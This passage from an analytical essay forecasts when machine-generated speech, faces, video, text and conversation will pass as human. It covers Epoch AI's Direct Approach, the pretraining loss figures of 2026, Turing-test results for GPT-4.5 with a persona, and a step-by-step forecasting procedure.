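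The formula gives about 0.3 nats per token for GPT-3, so an ideal judge would usually recognize its writing within a sentence. Yet ordinary readers were right only 52% of the time about its 200-word articles. Even at the top of the margin of error, they must have used only about 1/4,000 of the evidence. Epoch AI's guess that the factor is 53 applies to trained judges, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But they suggest that the factor differs enormously between people, so a forecast for one kind of judge may be useless for another.

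### The published dates

Epoch AI estimated when transformative AI will arrive by combining the required computing power with projections of spending, chip prices and better algorithms. The published version gives a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI cautions that these numbers come from extending current trends and aren't the authors' overall view.

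Epoch AI's staff guessed how long a passage a model must be able to write that could pass as scientific work, giving an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. They also guessed the slowdown factor, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. Because length grows so slowly with computing power, moving across the slowdown range changes the computing power needed by a factor of nearly four billion, and moving across the length range changes it by a factor of about 20 trillion.

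Other choices also changed the forecast dates. An early version of the calculation gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2041, and a 12% chance that it already existed. Epoch AI later corrected the calculation to account for transformative AI not existing yet. In October 2023 the group raised its estimate of yearly growth in spending on training from 34–91% to 146–246%.

The forecast also adjusts for the method's tendency to overstate how much computing power is needed, by shrinking every estimate toward 10²⁵ operations, roughly the largest training run at the time. An estimate of 10³² becomes 10³⁰, a hundredfold reduction. The median of 2029 therefore depends heavily on staff guesses and on how fast spending grows, and is of little use for predicting when any particular kind of text will pass as human.

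### Longer passages, with no single crossing

Under the Direct Approach, the date when generated text becomes indistinguishable from human text depends on the text's length. Each time D halves, the length of passage that can pass doubles, so a model might pass with paragraphs long before articles, and with articles long before books. With fixed algorithms, going from a 200-word article to a book of 100,000 tokens would take roughly 10¹⁷ times as much computing power. Better algorithms would reduce this, but books could still come many years after articles.

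The model of video in an earlier section predicts the same pattern, measured in seconds instead of tokens. In principle, the calculation applies to anything a model generates one token at a time, including speech from the many systems that predict one sound code at a time.

The prediction that models will pass as human over gradually longer texts depends partly on an assumption that evidence of machine authorship accumulates at a steady rate. Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as a process whose statistics don't change over the course of a text, and they acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, because a word can depend on something much earlier. A contradiction between two chapters of a novel, for example, shows up only in a long text. If such contradictions are common, models could pass with short stories and still take much longer to pass with novels than the formula predicts.

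Sempere also raises the possibility that a model's writing might be nearly indistinguishable from a person's but occasionally contain a clear giveaway, like the badly drawn hands in generated pictures. Suppose one token in a thousand is something no person would write, and everything else is perfect. The giveaways raise the model's loss on human text by only 0.001 nats per token, so by the formula an ideal judge needs about 2,940 tokens. But a judge reading the model's own writing would reach a giveaway after about 1,000 tokens on average, and would then be certain.

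A threefold error is small for this method, and Sempere doesn't expect much harm from it either. It matters more that once engineers fix the giveaway, text of any length would pass as human, though the loss would have fallen by only 0.001. Fixing one last flaw could thus make generated text suddenly indistinguishable from human writing, and anyone watching the loss would miss the change.

A model can also have a very high loss and still write text that is hard to distinguish from a person's. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words containing Z, but a judge might read several paragraphs before noticing that the letter was missing.

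### Ability without imitation

The forecast of transformative AI assumes that indistinguishability implies competence. If a model's scientific papers had a defect that real scientists' papers didn't, a good enough judge could use it to tell the two apart. Critics reply that a convincing paper could report experiments nobody ran, and that science requires observing the world as well as writing about it. Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge unlimited time and tools, so the judge could presumably try to repeat the experiments. But that would take much more than the text, which is all the mathematics covers.

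The assumption doesn't work in reverse, because a system can do a task well without imitating people. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a program that is very good at Go but plays unlike any person. Similarly, developers may find a way to automate research that takes less computing power than copying researchers word for word. Sempere therefore describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the computing power needed. This weakens it as a forecast of ability, but doesn't affect the estimate of how long a passage can be and still pass as human.

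That estimate uses the loss of a base model, while most people use assistants, whose extra training makes them more useful but moves their style away from human writing. A company's published loss could therefore fall steadily while readers who know its chatbot recognize the output as easily as before. A defender of the method could answer that developers can always use the base model or train an assistant to imitate people. In that case, the calculation estimates what is possible, and the writing people encounter may be much easier to identify.

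Ability can also rise without any improvement in the loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those with equally good base models, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% range 35–75%). The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured the loss on code or on web text.

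### The loss figures of 2026

When the Direct Approach appeared, the leading companies rarely published their losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures and argued that developers should use log-perplexity, the average loss per token, as a shared measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These scores mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

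*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

A fixed scaling law predicts such a bend only if developers suddenly increase computing power much faster than before. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the remaining divergence, so each one removes less than the one before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the losses plotted against training computation, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

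Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with recipes and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, which is toward the slow end of the range Epoch AI had assumed. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so progress on large models may have been different.

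In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the bend, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. This would be a gap between releases of the kind described in the second section. The explanation fits an observation by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being released almost three years apart. But gw presents it only as a baseline for judging other explanations.

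The figures may also be misleading. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how later models divide text into tokens. Differences in tokenization also make companies hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss per token is lower for the same text. In December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve in an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That curve also falls over time.

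Even with perfect measurements, nobody could yet convert these losses into passage lengths, because that requires knowing the entropy. The Direct Approach uses the constant E in the scaling law as its estimate of the entropy. Critics objected from the start that E is only the lowest loss that one kind of model can reach on one kind of data. Barnett replied that E should equal the entropy if the models are flexible enough, but agreed that real models might fall short, for example because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If E were 0.01 nats above the true entropy, an ideal judge would never need more than about 294 tokens to reach odds of 19 to 1, however large the model became.

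Larsen and colleagues list the unknown floor among four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, so the floor, which is the entropy of OpenAI's code, is presumably lower than that. The table shows what a fall in loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.69 would mean under three assumed values of the floor.

| Assumed entropy | D at a loss of 0.91 | D at 0.76 | D at 0.69 | Growth in passing length, 0.91 to 0.69 |
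|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 1.6 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 2.2 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 6.5 times |

If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months. That would nearly triple the length of code that can pass as human-written if the entropy is 0.65, but an ideal judge would hardly notice the improvement if the entropy is 0.30. OpenAI's figures include no comparable series for prose.

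## What the six cases share and where they differ

We can't yet predict from loss figures when generated speech, pictures or text will pass as real, so forecasters have to rely mainly on records of what people could and couldn't detect. The table compares the six records. "Largest step" means the biggest change between one system or version and the next.

| | Speech | Computer graphics | Faces | Photographs and video | Text | Conversation |
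|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2008–2026 | 1986–2015 | 2017–2026 | 2022–2026 | 2019–2026 | 1966–2026 |
| Main measure | Naturalness ratings, later fooling rates | d′ | d′ | Accuracy | Accuracy | Share of interrogators fooled |
| Shape of the curve | Gradual to 2016, then a jump | Slow fall, from two points | Steep fall, then an apparent rise | Fall of unclear shape | Smooth fall with model size | Little progress, then a jump |
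| Largest single step | WaveNet closed about half the gap to human speech | Softer shadows raised "real" answers from 38% to 72% | ProGAN cut d′ from 2.6 to 0.5 | Accuracy fell from 71% to 54% | From GPT-2 to GPT-3, accuracy fell from 58% to 50% | A persona raised GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73% |
| Flaw removed at that step | Muffled sound | Perfectly sharp shadows | No single one known | Hands, among others | No single one known | Probably the assistant's manner |
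| Easiest test passed | Short clips heard singly | Plain box seen through a blurring camera | Faces 64 pixels across | Five-second silent clips begun from a real frame | News articles of 200 words | Five minutes of typed chat |
| Hardest test still failed | Clone beside a real meeting recording | Portraits from 2013–2015 | Unedited ChatGPT portraits | Five-second clips made from text alone | Articles read by regular chatbot users | Spoken conversation |
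| Reversal | Only in the ratings | None found | Accuracy rose from 48% to 85%, with different generators | None found | Among experienced readers | None found |

These steps differ in kind. An experimenter softened the shadows in otherwise identical pictures, while the figures for photographs are averages for two groups of generators released years apart.

In all six cases, systems passed an easy test while still failing a harder one.

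### Steps larger than usual

A step is unusually large only by comparison with earlier progress, and just three of the records allow that comparison.

Text shows no such step, because the apparent jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 reflects the gap between their releases. In speech, WaveNet's step was probably larger than a normal year's progress in the earlier Blizzard Challenges, though the two sets of results are on different scales.

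Conversation shows the clearest sudden drop in d′. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In their next test, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figures were 54% and 67%. Between those tests d′ fell only from about 0.4 to 0.3, but less than a year later it was −0.9 for GPT-4.5. Part of this second drop may come from the switch to a three-party test, and LLaMa, the other model given a persona, reached only −0.2.

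ProGAN's step for faces is the largest of all in d′, but nobody measured the progress before it. Pass marks explain some announcements that generated output had become indistinguishable from the real thing, such as the one about the 2024 voice clones, but they don't explain any of the largest steps.

### One fix or many

The persona is the best example of a single change that mattered to human judges, and the same effect appears with an older model. GPT-3.5 passed in only 20% of the 2023 games, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. The following year, with a persona, its d′ was about 0.4.

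Speech systems were tested under tighter control, although no human judge was trying to detect them. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, played long recorded conversations to five models that can listen and speak at the same time. All five eventually broke down or ran out of memory. One of them, PersonaPlex, began coherently but was repeating a phrase after six minutes, fell silent after nine and was talking gibberish by the thirteenth.

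PersonaPlex and a similar model, Moshi, showed faults in long runs that a one-minute test would have missed. Both keep only about the last four minutes in memory. Every long run of either model ended in gibberish until the researchers also kept the first entry in memory, after which none did. Keeping 128 early entries worked no better than keeping that one. Keeping the first entry didn't stop repetition, which needed a separate penalty on recently used words. Even with both fixes, PersonaPlex fell silent for long periods in 47.5% of runs.

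In the other records, flaws mostly faded together or remained together, like the nine faults that listeners named in open speech systems.

### Where judges caught up

Text is the clearest case of judges getting better at detection, because regular chatbot users learned to recognize patterns in chatbot writing that other readers couldn't. For faces, training the judges helped a little, but the large rise in accuracy probably came from a change of generators.

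In conversation, unlike most of the other cases, researchers kept testing the same old system, ELIZA. It passed as human 22% of the time in 2023 and 2024 and 23% in 2025, so interrogators apparently became neither better nor worse at recognizing it. This is weak evidence about modern chatbots, since someone could learn a lot about how ChatGPT writes without getting better at recognizing ELIZA. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate, but knowledge of language models gave no such advantage in the later tests.

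### Six tasks, one method

Some of the differences between the six records may come from the tests rather than the technology. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check because it used nearly the same single-item test for six tasks. The study collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models, then had 1,916 judges decide whether individual answers came from a person or a machine. The d′ values here are calculated from the average rates.

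| Task | Human answers recognized | Machine answers recognized | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning a picture | 67% | 46% | 0.3 |
| Answering a word with another word | 58% | 47% | 0.1 |
| Typed conversation, read afterwards | 66% | 47% | 0.3 |
| Naming a picture's main color | 55% | 61% | 0.4 |
| Naming three objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.4 |
| Looking around a picture | 63% | 50% | 0.3 |

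Accuracy was between 53% and 58% on every task. It varied more between models than between tasks. Judges caught 37% of the captions from one model and 60% of those from another.

However, a single word or color gives a judge very little evidence. For the last task, judges saw a record of where someone's eyes had moved, and they did no better than chance even when the researchers had laid the same eye movements over different pictures. Their failure to identify the machines in that task is therefore weak evidence of how humanlike the machines were. The machines in the three vision tasks also responded to pictures rather than generating them, so the study can't be used to check the records for faces, photographs or video.

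The type of test affected judges' accuracy much more than the task did. Judges who read finished conversations were right 57% of the time, but those who could question a person and GPT-3.5 themselves were right every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes identified itself as an AI when asked a personal or unsafe question. When the researchers used a Llama model with its safeguards disabled, 28 new judges made some mistakes, though they did better in longer conversations. GPT-4o also did well on all six tasks, where judges were right 44% to 56% of the time, but interrogators in Jones and Bergen's live test had recognized it 79% of the time.

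Software again found clues that people missed. In the word-association task described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*, a simple trained program recognized 91% of the machines' answers, while people recognized 47%.

### How often technologies jump

The six records are too few to show how common sudden progress is, so it helps to look at other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends, such as bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It again measured the size of a jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate.

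| Jump | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|
| More than 10 years of progress | 20 of 38 |
| More than 100 years | 15 of 38 |
| More than 100 years, and clearly off the earlier trend | 12 of 38 |

These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary trend jumps, because AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from people who answered its questions online. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies and supposes that perhaps a third of those would meet the strictest standard.

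How often a trend jumps also depends on what it measures. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Trends closer to a product's overall purpose averaged 0.3, and none had a jump equal to more than a hundred years of progress. Detection accuracy is closer to overall purpose, since it reflects every flaw a judge can notice. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress.

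This gives forecasters only limited reassurance, because a jump of three years' progress wouldn't count but could still ruin a forecast about voice cloning. Badly chosen tests can also produce huge jumps in scores. For example, d′ fell by about 0.5 between ELIZA in 1966 and GPT-4.5 without a persona in 2025. At that rate, the further drop when GPT-4.5 was given a persona would have taken about 150 years.

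Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how steady progress can produce a real jump. Airplanes gradually gained speed and range, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By the time they could, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace points out that someone tracking the speed of rockets could have foreseen the similar jump that came when missiles first crossed the ocean. A chatbot's grasp of human conversation may likewise improve for years while its assistant-like manner still reveals that it is a machine.

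AI Impacts (2020) estimates that machines took over 30 years to go from novice to expert level at draughts, about 20 at the video game StarCraft and only three at image classification. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* finds that on technical benchmarks AI passed average people in late 2022 and experts in the field in 2025. These times concern skill at a task, so they are only a rough guide to the delay between fooling naive judges and fooling trained ones. But they suggest that a delay of several years is normal, and for text the delay has already been at least five years.

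### What each side has to explain

The best evidence for gradual arrival is the series of eight text models, because one team tested them all and their many sizes left little room for a gap between releases. Judges' complaints also support it, because they usually name several faults. GPT-4.5 is harder to explain as gradual arrival, because a change in written instructions alone took it from a machine most judges caught to one they picked as human over real people.

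One good explanation is that the underlying ability had been growing all along. When the models were given personas, d′ fell from 0.4 for GPT-3.5 to −0.2 for LLaMa and −0.9 for GPT-4.5, which looks much less abrupt than the difference between GPT-4.5 with and without a persona. Researchers who had tested every model with good instructions might have predicted the crossing, but anyone who saw only the models' ordinary behavior would have lacked this evidence. WaveNet's advance is harder to explain this way because its developers built a new kind of sound generator.

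The case that systems become indistinguishable suddenly rests on GPT-4.5's persona, WaveNet and perhaps ProGAN. The softened shadows show that one flaw can matter greatly to viewers, and the memory fix shows that a serious fault can have a very small cause. But anyone arguing for sudden arrival has to explain why GPT-4.5's persona did more than remove a flaw. WaveNet improved speech suddenly but left other flaws in place, so a sudden improvement doesn't necessarily make a system indistinguishable.

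### A forecasting procedure

The record suggests a fairly simple way to make a forecast that someone can later score.

1. **Write the test first.** Specify the judges, the length, the real material and the pass mark. State who may choose the best output or write the machine's instructions, and whether a machine that seems more human than people counts as passing.
2. **Track paired accuracy.** Test several systems each time, keep an old one in every round, and convert the results to d′. Use enough judgments to show a pass. If the pass mark is 60% and judges are truly guessing, about 150 independent judgments give an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is below the mark. If their true accuracy is 55%, it takes about 600.
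3. **Record the cues.** Ask what made real items seem real as well as what gave the fakes away. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that interrogators took small typos, gaps in knowledge and informal answers as signs of a person. A developer can add all of these with a few sentences of instructions, so a machine that fails mainly for lack of them could pass very soon.
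4. **Fix one component at a time.** If accuracy barely changes, other flaws are still giving the system away. If it collapses, the forecaster has found the fix to watch for.
5. **Give two dates.** Extrapolate d′ separately for naive and trained judges, then allow for a sudden fix.

### Spoken conversation as a worked question

Suppose we want to forecast when untrained adults, after listening to one minute of conversation with a person and one minute with a machine, will correctly pick the person no more than 60% of the time. The operator may write any instructions for the machine. The machine also passes if judges pick it as the person more often than they pick the real person.

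This example starts from the September 2025 experiment in *Human or Machine?*, where the best English system had a d′ of about 1.6, equivalent to 87% accuracy in a paired test. We have no earlier spoken test from which to estimate a rate of progress, so the example uses the rough rate for generated photographs, whose d′ halved about every 18 months. It also assumes that trained judges start with twice the d′ of untrained judges, which makes each date for trained judges about 18 months later.

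| Pass mark, paired accuracy | d′ | Untrained judges | Trained judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.74 | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 60% | 0.36 | End of 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 55% | 0.18 | Mid-2030 | End of 2031 |

The forecast dates depend heavily on the borrowed rate. Untrained judges reach the 60% mark in late 2027 if d′ halves every year, but not until early 2030 if it halves every two years. A new test could check the rate now. If d′ halves every 18 months, listeners in December 2026 should pick the person from a pair about 74% of the time. If they still do so 87% of the time, the table's dates are too early.

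The systems that failed in 2025 had faults in both voice and manner, which suggests that progress will be gradual. Better voices alone probably won't be enough. eCommerceNews describes a benchmark by the research platform Askable in which 300 people compared synthetic voices with clips from real interviews. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Voice had an Elo rating of 1,101 and the human recordings 1,045, which implies that listeners would prefer Gemini about 58% of the time. But the listeners were choosing the voice they liked and weren't trying to identify the human.

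One release could still fix several of these faults together. The six records contain three large steps (WaveNet, ProGAN and the persona) in about 70 years of combined history, counting conversation only from 2023, which suggests roughly a 4% chance of such a step each year. A forecaster might raise that to 10% for spoken conversation, because a model's usual manner has already hidden much of its ability in typed conversation. If the table gives a 50% chance of passing the 60% mark by the end of 2028, two years at 10% would raise that chance to about 60%.

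The date for trained judges is less certain, because nobody knows how much people could learn. *Human or Machine?* trained a program on ratings of 18 qualities of speech, and the program classified 96% of the conversations correctly, compared with 73% for people. The conversations evidently contained many cues that most listeners missed.

Passing as human on a live phone call would be harder for the machine than any of this. If questioning the machine doubled the caller's d′, every date in the table would be another 18 months later. Twenty-minute calls would also expose the kinds of breakdown that Kim, Godiva and colleagues found, at least until developers fix them.
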